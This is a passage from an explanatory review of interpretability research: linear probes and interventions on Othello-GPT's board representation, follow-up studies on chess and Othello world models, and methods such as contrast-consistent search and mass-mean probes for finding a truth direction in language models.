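The table lists a puzzling 90.9% accuracy for the "mine"/"yours" probe at $x^0$. In the paper's notation, $x^0$ is the residual stream before the first layer, which contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. This can't be enough to classify so much of the board, and the two black/white probes score only about 62% there. The "mine"/"yours" column probably starts one layer later than the others. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the linear black/white probe doesn't get above 75% at any layer.

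### Changing the board by adding a vector

A linear probe makes the intervention much simpler than the gradient descent of Li and colleagues. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues add the probe's "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the "empty" direction removes the disc. They tested both on 1,000 cases and counted errors in the same way as the first study.

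| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient descent on the two-layer probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 errors | 0.10 errors |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 errors | 0.02 errors |

For flips, the two methods differ by about two errors per hundred cases, so they are equally good for practical purposes. Vector addition is more informative because the same vector works in all positions, whereas gradient descent on a two-layer probe could require a different change to the activation in each one. The vector turns a white disc black when Black is about to move and a black disc white when White is, as the mine/yours account predicts. A fixed direction for "black" could not do both. The vector also can't be changing many other tiles by accident, because the list of legal moves would then be wrong more often.

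Nanda's earlier attempts were less successful. In a handful of positions, he reversed the sign of the activation's projection onto the "mine" direction after a single layer. This worked in the first case he tried, but another case needed the edit one layer earlier, and the best edit strength varied. Editing two discs at once had a weaker effect. Newly legal moves also tended to get lower probabilities than moves that were already legal. The natural logarithm of a move's probability was typically about −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones, and an edit might raise it from −11 to only −4.

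The paper's more reliable results come from adding the vector at every layer. When Nanda and colleagues varied which layers they edited, the predictions changed properly only if they edited enough of them. One reason is that earlier layers have already written information into the stream. Another may be that later parts of the network compensate for damage to earlier ones, which they call the Hydra effect after a 2023 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues. Othello-GPT may be especially prone to this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's activations during training and so favors redundancy.

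A backup could be a second copy of the board along other directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for one at the end of layer 5, where a linear probe was 99.4% accurate. After the study removed the part of the activation along each tile's probe directions, a new probe trained on what was left was only 33% accurate. So there seems to be no second linear copy at that point. Later layers could still rebuild the original board by copying information from the activations at earlier moves, which none of these edits change.

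### Where the "empty" direction comes from

Since the residual stream is a sum, Nanda and colleagues could use the probe directions to trace how the network determines that a tile is empty. Except for the four central tiles, which are never empty, a tile is empty if nobody has played it, so the network only has to collect the earlier moves.

An attention head can do this by copying. When a head attends to the move A4, it multiplies the vector for A4 by two of its weight matrices and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Nanda and colleagues calculated this result for the heads in the first layer and compared it with the "empty" direction for the same tile. The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable tiles, so the two vectors are nearly opposite, even though one comes from the network's weights and the other from a probe fitted to its activations. The similarity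 is negative because the heads write "played", the opposite of "empty".

The information also appears where expected, at the first attention step. A probe could tell empty from occupied tiles with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% accuracy between it and the first MLP.

As a further check, they compared 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 with versions that had another legal move instead, and measured how much each head in the first layer changed the reading for A4. Some heads mattered only if the player to move had played A4, and others only if the opponent had. This is because some heads attend only to every second earlier move, and so collect only one player's moves. Such a head switches between Black's moves and White's as the game goes on, but it always attends to the same side relative to the player to move. This may be where "mine" and "yours" come from, because a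 head can separate the two players' moves by counting back from the current position, without determining which player is Black.

The probe directions also helped interpret neurons. The input weights of neuron 1393 lined up with the directions for "empty" at C0, "yours" at D1 and "mine" at E2, which matches the earlier examples. The probe directions accounted for only 64% of these weights.

Nanda gives an example of how this kind of reading can go wrong. Several neurons in layer 4 seemed to compute whether particular tiles were empty, which was strange because the network could have computed this in its first layer. In fact, these neurons mainly raised the score of the tile as a next move. Only an empty tile can be a legal move, so a high score is good evidence that the tile is empty, and the probe, which Nanda had trained at layer 6, had mixed the two properties. A probe can therefore be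 very accurate even when its direction partly represents a different, correlated feature. This has little effect on predicting the board, but it makes it much harder to find out which component computes what.

### Flipped discs

Nanda also looked at which parts of the network contribute to "mine" and "yours". In one example, the MLP layers contributed little for most tiles but a lot for the discs the opponent had just captured. He suggested that the MLPs might detect captures and the attention heads might combine them over the course of the game.

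Nanda and colleagues then trained probes to predict which discs the latest move had flipped, and found that the network represents these captures linearly. Most tiles don't flip on any given move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe predicts. This score rose from 75% at $x^0$ to 97% at $x^5$.

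To test whether the network uses this feature, they picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its tile. If the network uses the feature, its predictions should then match a board on which that disc had not been flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is clear but weaker than that of adding the "mine" or "empty" direction, and the network evidently has other information about who owns the disc.

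Othello-GPT can't track the board through a whole game as a person would, by applying each move's flips to the previous position. Each update would need at least one more layer, and the network has 8 layers while a game has up to 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues call the "flipped" feature a hint about how the network tracks the board without updating it move by move. One possibility, which they don't discuss, follows from the rules. A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so a network that had recorded the flips at each earlier move would only have to find the latest move that affected a tile and check whether the player or the opponent made it. This wouldn't explain how the network determines the flips.

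### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the legal moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing two layers: the earliest at which the probes got all 64 tiles right, and the earliest at which the network's final matrix, applied to that layer's output, gave exactly the legal moves.

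From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came before the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. This could be partly because a correct list of moves doesn't require all 64 tiles. But the trend was similar when the comparison required only 90% of the tiles, or only the tiles that make the legal moves legal.

Towards the end of a game, there are few empty tiles and more of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. For example, an empty tile surrounded by the opponent's discs is a good guess for a legal move. The probes also become less accurate at this stage. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the network tracks the board less because it has a simpler rule, or learned the rule because it has trouble computing the board.

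The network still uses the board in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the intervention on 1,000 positions from after move 30, the average number of errors was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without it. They therefore suggest that the network uses several mechanisms together to predict moves. Alternatively, the early layers may make a rough prediction that the later layers refine using the board. The network's predictions do improve with depth. When they applied the final matrix after the first layer, the most probable move was illegal 21.5% of the time, and this fell at every layer until it reached 0.1% after the last. Either way, the linear board doesn't fully explain how the network plays.

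### What the tiles have in common

The probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three states of 64 tiles. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have parts in common. Their probe has a vector $a_t$ for each tile and a vector $f_c$ for each state, where the states are again "mine", "yours" and "empty". It turns the activation $h$ into a matrix $B(h)$ through a linear map and gives each combination the score

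$$a_t^\top B(h)\, f_c.$$

This probe, which uses 52 numbers for each tile and 2 for each state, was 99% accurate with only 58% as many parameters as the 192 separate directions. A standard method of compressing the directions to the same size, which ignores the division into tiles and states, was 85% accurate. The tile vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a tile's vector belonged to adjacent tiles, considerably more than for probes trained on artificial activations.

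Interventions based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several tiles at once. Adding the ordinary probe directions also left almost no errors. However, the researchers tried many intervention strengths for every test case, which makes low error rates easier to get.

This is consistent with the linear result, since the score for each tile and state is still a weighted sum of the activation's entries. But it suggests that a list of separate directions leaves out how they relate to one another. The three researchers claim only that the directions can be described as combinations of tile vectors and state vectors, not that the network itself combines them.

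### Whose categories?

Nanda and colleagues see their result as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are the obvious categories to a person, and the rules use them, but colour only determines who starts. If we swap the colours of all the discs and the player to move, the legal moves stay the same. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so "mine" and "yours" suit its task better. With these labels, a network needs only one version of neuron 1393 instead of one for each player.

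In the paper, Wattenberg uses gravity to illustrate the problem. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons has the value 1 when they are one unit apart, 4 at two units and 9 at three. The neuron linearly represents the square of the distance, which is what the force depends on, but a researcher looking for distance will conclude that the network represents it nonlinearly. The paper concludes that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

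The example raises again the problem that a suitable choice of features might make any representation linear.

### Confirmation or flexibility?

The hypothesis seemed to fail for black and white, and then a researcher who favoured it found other labels for which it held. Stated that simply, this looks suspicious. Olah had predicted only that there were some simpler linear features underneath, without naming the labels. If "mine" and "yours" had failed too, a supporter could have proposed other labels, and no number of failures would have shown that no such features existed.

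However, the new labels leave very little room for fitting the answer to the data. "Mine" and "yours" follow from the board and the turn alone. A researcher could make any representation linear by defining a tile as "up" whenever some arbitrary direction gives a positive value, but that label would have no meaning outside the network. Depending on whose turn it is, "mine" and "yours" either match black and white or reverse them on all 64 tiles at once, and the same rule has to work in every position of every game. That single change would be very unlikely to raise the accuracy from 75% to over 99% if the network didn't use it. Garg's baselines also rule out that the new labels are simply easier to predict.

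The labels also led to results that the probes were not fitted to produce. Adding the directions changed the predicted moves correctly, and the first layer has heads that separate the two players' moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours" at each layer. Evidence from other games matters more for the question of flexibility in choosing labels, because the labels were already known by then. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing models also succeeded with "mine" and "yours" but failed with white and black. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about models that play Go.

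The evidence is very strong that Othello-GPT represents "mine" and "yours" linearly. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues measured. Linear probes for black and white do fail, because the colour of a disc is a nonlinear function of the features that the network stores. But Li and colleagues were mistaken to infer from that failure that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

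Nanda calls the result "moderate evidence" that networks in general represent features as directions. He thinks the outcome was in doubt beforehand, and writes that a nonlinear representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks. He also gives reasons for caution in extending the result to language models. Othello has exact rules and a single correct board, and a network that only has to predict legal moves can devote much of its capacity to representing that board. With two directions for each tile, the board could take up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions. Language models have far more to represent relative to their size, so they may rely on shortcuts that need less capacity than the full record Othello-GPT keeps.

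## Later tests on game-playing models

The Othello experiments support the claims that a linear probe can decode the board from one network's activations and that the network uses this representation of the board to predict moves. A further claim is that the network applies the rules uniformly, treating a line of trapped discs the same way wherever it is on the board and whatever moves led to it. Later studies tested these claims on smaller and larger networks, on chess and on new tasks, and found that one can be true without the others.

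### A board the network doesn't use

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffrey Chiu trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones over 99%. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on all of them. Probes on the first layer's output were about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers, reaching 91% in the eight-layer network.

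To test whether the networks use the board, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. They ran a network on the game with one move, edited the activation at a single layer to encode the board after the other move, and checked whether the network's scores came to resemble those for the other game. The scores did so in the eight-layer network, mostly for edits at the middle layers and early in the game. A four-layer network with only one head gave similar results. The edits didn't have this effect in the one-layer networks, even though the probes could read most of the board. These results are averages over only 50 games.

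A one-layer network has little opportunity to use a representation of the board. Its only layer is followed by the unembedding, which takes weighted sums, and no weighted sum of tile states can determine whether a move is legal. The 91% figure may also overstate how much of the board the one-layer networks represent. They too have attention heads that collect one player's moves, and Garg's baseline, which ignores flips, gets 81% of tiles right.

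Similarly, linear probes were 99.5% accurate at the last two layers of the eight-layer network, but editing the board there had no effect on its predictions. So even when a network does use the board, a probe's accuracy doesn't show at which layer.

### Comparing networks without labels

Probing also depends on choosing the right labels, as the failure with black and white showed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to do without labels. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the games collected by Li and colleagues. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the results worse. GPT-2's error rate on championship games was 13.6% with pretraining and 5.6% without it.

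They then compared the models' activations using a method for matching the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ contain two models' activations for the same games, the aim is to find a linear map

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|W F_1 - F_2\|.$$

The supervised version is given pairs of activations that belong to the same point in the same game. Without these pairs, the unsupervised version trains a second network to distinguish mapped activations from real ones and adjusts $W$ to make that network misclassify them, then refines $W$ using the pairs that match best. A good match would matter for the linear representation hypothesis because, if $F_2 \approx W F_1$, a probe with weights $v$ on the second model corresponds to a probe with weights $W^\top v$ on the first. Any property that is linear in the second model would then also be linear in the first.

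Yuan and Søgaard write that all models achieve "up to 99% accuracy" in unsupervised grounding, by which they mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without being shown one. But their alignment results measure the cosine similarity between two models' activations, not accuracy on a labelled board, and the highest value is 97.2%. Across the seven pairs of models they compared, the unsupervised similarities on synthetic games ranged from 73% to 97%.

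The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. When those games were synthetic, the models predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so they probably didn't have an accurate representation of the board. Bart and Mistral, the most similar pair, had error rates of 32% and 34%. They may share something simpler, such as a count of the moves made. The study does show that very different models can learn to make legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence for a board representation considerably stronger than that of the earlier studies. This seems wrong to me, because the earlier studies checked their probes against real boards and intervened on the models' board representations.

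### Chess, and the strength of the players

*Othello-GPT* was trained on random games, and Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the network trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many, to predict the next character in written records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The earlier chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), had used only prompts to test how well its model tracked the board.

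Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. They were 99.1% accurate on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. Untrained networks score this high partly because many squares are empty. The F1 scores for individual kinds of piece were at least 0.97 on the trained networks and at most 0.68 on the untrained ones.

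Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so these probes can't show whether the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" or as white and black. The evidence that it uses "mine" and "yours" comes from the other chess probes mentioned in the previous section.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for that square. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

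| 16-layer network | Original board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| With intervention | 85.4 | 92.0 |

Most of the improvement from 40.5% to 92% could come from the network no longer moving the deleted piece, which doesn't require it to treat the square as empty. But the table also contains evidence that the network does treat it as empty. With the intervention, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the original board but only 8% were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved to its square. The edits were less precise than in Othello, and deleting one pawn made the probe's readings of other pawns less distinct.

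Unlike random games, human games also reflect the players' skill. Estimating that skill helps a network predict moves, since weaker players make worse ones. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of a chess player's strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 69.3% accurate on an untrained one.

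To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen subtracted the average activation in 2,000 games by weaker players from the average in 2,000 games by stronger ones. He added the resulting vector while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. The 16-layer network's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector lowered the win rate to 11.9%, although the network still made legal moves more than 98% of the time.

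The effect was much larger in games that started with 20 random moves, where adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. The network was probably imitating weak players because the opening looked like theirs, and the vector corrected this. So the 2.6-fold improvement doesn't mean that the vector gave the network new chess ability.

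### A bag of heuristics?

Interventions can show that a network uses an internal representation of the board, but not how it computes that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on reverse-engineering Othello-GPT, argues that the network does so by combining many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

For example, one neuron activates if the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", as if the opponent's new disc had trapped the discs next to it. This is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may still belong to the player to move, and the network then needs more layers to arrive at the right board. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

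The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network predicts legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons each recognised a group of patterns for a single move, with F1 scores above 0.99. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, switching them off raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress legal moves, which may help the network give all legal moves the same probability. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because some moves, such as those to corners, are impossible at the start.

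Readers of the post replied that any fast parallel computation looks like this when its internals are examined. A computer program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops also carries out a long series of local checks. A network that performs all the checks at once has no visible loop, but a short description might still generate all of them. Another reader pointed out that the network has to work with partial results because it can't update a finished board move by move. Even a general rule would need a separate copy for each place on the board, and might not take fewer resources than a collection of specific rules.

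These replies convincingly explain the large number of specialised neurons, which we would expect in either case, but not why a rule would give wrong answers in some positions and have no equivalent elsewhere on the board. However, the researchers worked out only one such rule in detail, and they say they can't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

Networks can learn more than simple heuristics in other settings. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. But Leela isn't a language model, and it receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

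### Same board, same moves

A network that applies the rules uniformly should allow the same continuations after any two games that reach the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test this without looking inside the network.

They first show why counting legal moves isn't enough. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the grid, would still make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

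Their compression test takes two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other, meaning it gives every move a probability above 1%. One rejected continuation counts as a failure. The distinction test takes two different positions and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model distinguishes correctly, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

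Vafa and colleagues tried this on transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. But the models passed the compression test in 5% to 50% of cases, and a street map reconstructed from their routes contained physically impossible streets. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal detours, the model trained on shortest routes completed a valid route 8% of the time, compared with 99% without detours. So a probe can recover the current location from a model that lacks a coherent map.

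They also tested both networks that Li and colleagues had trained on Othello. The last column gives the share of games in which the network made no illegal moves when random legal moves replaced 10% of its own.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

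Nanda and colleagues found the linear board in the network trained on synthetic games. That network passes the study's tests almost perfectly, so its behaviour is close to uniform, even if it combines many local rules to produce it. People who cite the study as evidence against world models in general often miss this result.

The compression score of the championship network is harder to interpret. A model can predict human players better by treating two games with the same board differently, because the earlier moves reveal how strong the players are, as Karvonen's chess networks show. A legal but unlikely move could therefore fall below the 1% threshold in one game and not the other. But this can't explain why the network makes illegal moves after a detour. The detours probably lead to positions that are unlike those in its 140,000 training games and for which it has no reliable rules.

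### New tasks

A network that predicts legal moves might still not use the board position when it learns something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks small new tasks. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples. For each dataset, they randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every board position, so two move sequences that led to the same position always had the same value. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined its predictions for other sequences.

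A board that isn't in the dataset has no correct prediction, but a network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The study scores each tendency from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
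|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello didn't help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer more likely to confuse different ones. For four other kinds of network, the training improved the score for treating identical boards alike but lowered the score for telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only predicts moves can do so without telling them apart at that point. In support of this, all the networks gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it also often got some tiles wrong but kept the set of legal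 moves correct.

These networks differed from those in the earlier Othello studies. The paper reports in one place that their most probable moves were legal about 90% of the time and in another nearly 100%, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. The test also used only opening sequences of up to ten moves, and its random-value tasks were unusual because two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite values. Networks that scored better on the random tasks also did better on more natural ones, such as judging which colour has more discs.

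The results don't contradict the evidence that the models represent the board linearly. Retraining a network for a new task normally uses activations from the last layer, where the network has already turned the board into predictions about moves. In the eight-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues studied, the board could still be read from the last layers, but changing it there no longer affected the output. Training on activations from the middle layers instead would help show whether the board is unavailable for new tasks or the usual way of retraining fails to use it.

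## Finding a direction for truth in language models

A probe trained on Othello games can be checked against the board. In ordinary text, a probe can be checked against whether statements are true or false, and several groups have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A truth direction should work whatever the statements are about, so the same threshold should separate "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital of France is Rome."

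A direction for truth could be useful because a model's output does not reliably reflect the information in its activations. A model that learns to predict text written by people may repeat their misconceptions even if its activations represent them as false. A direction that only predicted the model's output would not help in these cases.

A direction could also track how probable a text is, which often coincides with whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between the truth of simple statements and the log-probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. It was 0.85 for statements that a city is in a certain country, but −0.63 for statements that a city is *not* in a certain country. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although "France" would make the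 statement false. Negated statements can therefore help distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction.

### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

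They take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". They run the model on both texts and record an activation vector for each. One of the two texts is true, but they also differ in their last word, and a probe that detected only the word "Yes" would always give the two texts opposite answers. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The probe then turns each centred activation $\tilde\phi$ into a probability that the text is true,

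$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero if one of the probabilities is zero. The table shows why the method needs both.

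| $p^+$ and $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Consistency alone would allow a probe that always answers 0.5, and confidence alone would allow one that calls everything false. The probe answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The last row has the same loss but the opposite answer, because the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options on each test set and kept the better one, so their evaluation uses labels to choose between the two, and their accuracies can't fall below 50%.

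They tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment that made each answer equally common. The method did worse on GPT-J, the only one of the six that, like today's chatbots, simply predicts each token from the ones before it. It reached 61.7% there, compared with 78.1% for logistic regression.

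To test whether the direction just repeats the model's output, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed at about 83%. So the direction can contain information that the output doesn't reflect. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual rather than because the model imitated false answers. The misleading questions had little effect on the other models.

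The directions also worked on new datasets. One found using only Amazon reviews was 71.8% accurate on average when applied to the others. A simpler method, principal component analysis, came close at 70.1% without using either loss term. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and here the vectors were the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations. Correctness therefore seems to be one of the largest differences between the two texts. But any other property that a statement and its negation never share would satisfy the loss as well as truth does.

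### Simple true and false statements

Many questions in those datasets concern things like the tone of a review, which makes it hard to tell what a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark instead wrote datasets of short, uncontroversial statements. Each follows one template and covers one topic: which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or whether one number is larger or smaller than another. They made other datasets by negating the statements about cities and Spanish words, or by joining two statements about cities with "and" or "or". For further tests, they took three collections from earlier work that are more varied and sometimes ambiguous.

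Marks and Tegmark also tried to remove shortcuts by drawing the false countries in the same proportions as the true ones, so that statements ending in "China", for example, would not be true more often than others. Garg later checked for such shortcuts by training classifiers on the wording alone, which did little better than chance on most of the datasets. To detect probes that respond to probability, Marks and Tegmark added a dataset without factual statements, in which each text ends with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one.

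Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which activations to study. The prompt gave a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and ended with an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a run where "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", making the statement true, and measured how far the output moved towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered. One was at the city's name and probably represented the city. Another was just before the answer and already encoded the word "true" or "false". The third was at the end of the statement, including its full stop. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the model stores the statement's truth there, and they used these activations in all the later experiments.

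### How separation changes with model size

Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so if its top components separate true from false statements, truth must account for much of the variation. Marks and Tegmark found this separation for their own datasets in the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't precede the statements with a prompt that could have drawn attention to truth. The main component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some of the more varied ones.

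The directions didn't always agree between datasets, though. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons of numbers clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, "larger" and "smaller" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. They separated in the same direction only in the 70-billion model. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13-billion model. Plain and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in the early layers, then at right angles, and then in the same direction in later layers.

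Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents truth together with another feature, such as the close association between Beijing and China. In plain statements the associated pairs are the true ones, and in negated statements they are the false ones. A short calculation shows how this could produce all three arrangements. Suppose truth adds $u$ to the activation of a true statement and $-u$ to that of a false one, while association adds $v$ or $-v$. True and false plain statements then differ by $2(u + v)$, and negated ones by $2(u - v)$. The dot product of $u+v$ and $u-v$ is

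$$(u + v) \cdot (u - v) = \|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2.$$

This is negative if association is the stronger feature, zero if the two are equally strong, and positive if truth is stronger. So the changes across layers and model sizes are what we would expect if truth gradually came to outweigh association. Averaging over both datasets cancels association and leaves only $2u$, which is a reason to train probes on statements together with their negations.

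### Mass-mean probes

The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they classify the training examples as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark propose a method that needs no fitting. With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average activations of true and false statements, the mass-mean direction and its probe are

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

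where $x$ is an activation after subtracting the overall mean. When the probe only has to classify more data of the same kind, they add a correction,

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around the average of their own class. They prove that this gives the same direction as logistic regression if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance and there is unlimited data.

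A two-dimensional example shows how the mass-mean and logistic regression directions can differ. Suppose truth adds $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature such as topic adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ or $(-0.5, -0.5)$. True statements are then at $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, and false ones at $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$. The topic cancels in the averages, so the mass-mean direction is $(2, 0)$, which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that is $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the topic direction and so removes the topic's interference.

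Both directions classify all four statements correctly, but they have different effects when added to an activation. Adding $(2, 0)$ to the false statement at $(-0.5, 0.5)$ moves it to $(1.5, 0.5)$, the true statement on the same topic. Adding $(1, -1)$, which lies along the logistic direction, changes the logistic probe's output by the same amount but moves the false statement to $(0.5, -0.5)$, the true statement on the other topic. To intervene on truth, we need the vector that the model adds to store it, even when logistic regression finds a different vector that reads it well.

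### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This held for logistic regression, mass-mean probes and contrast-consistent search. Mass-mean probes did worse than the others on the 7-billion-parameter model but about equally well on the larger ones.

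Training on statements together with their opposites improved the results. Mass-mean probes trained on plain and negated city statements were 96% accurate on negated Spanish statements in the 13-billion model and 99% accurate in the 70-billion model. Garg's wording-only classifier, trained and tested on the same data, scored 50%. Trained only on "larger" statements, the mass-mean probe was 7% accurate on "smaller" statements in the 13-billion model, which means that its direction separated the statements well but the wrong way round. In the 70-billion model it was 55% accurate.

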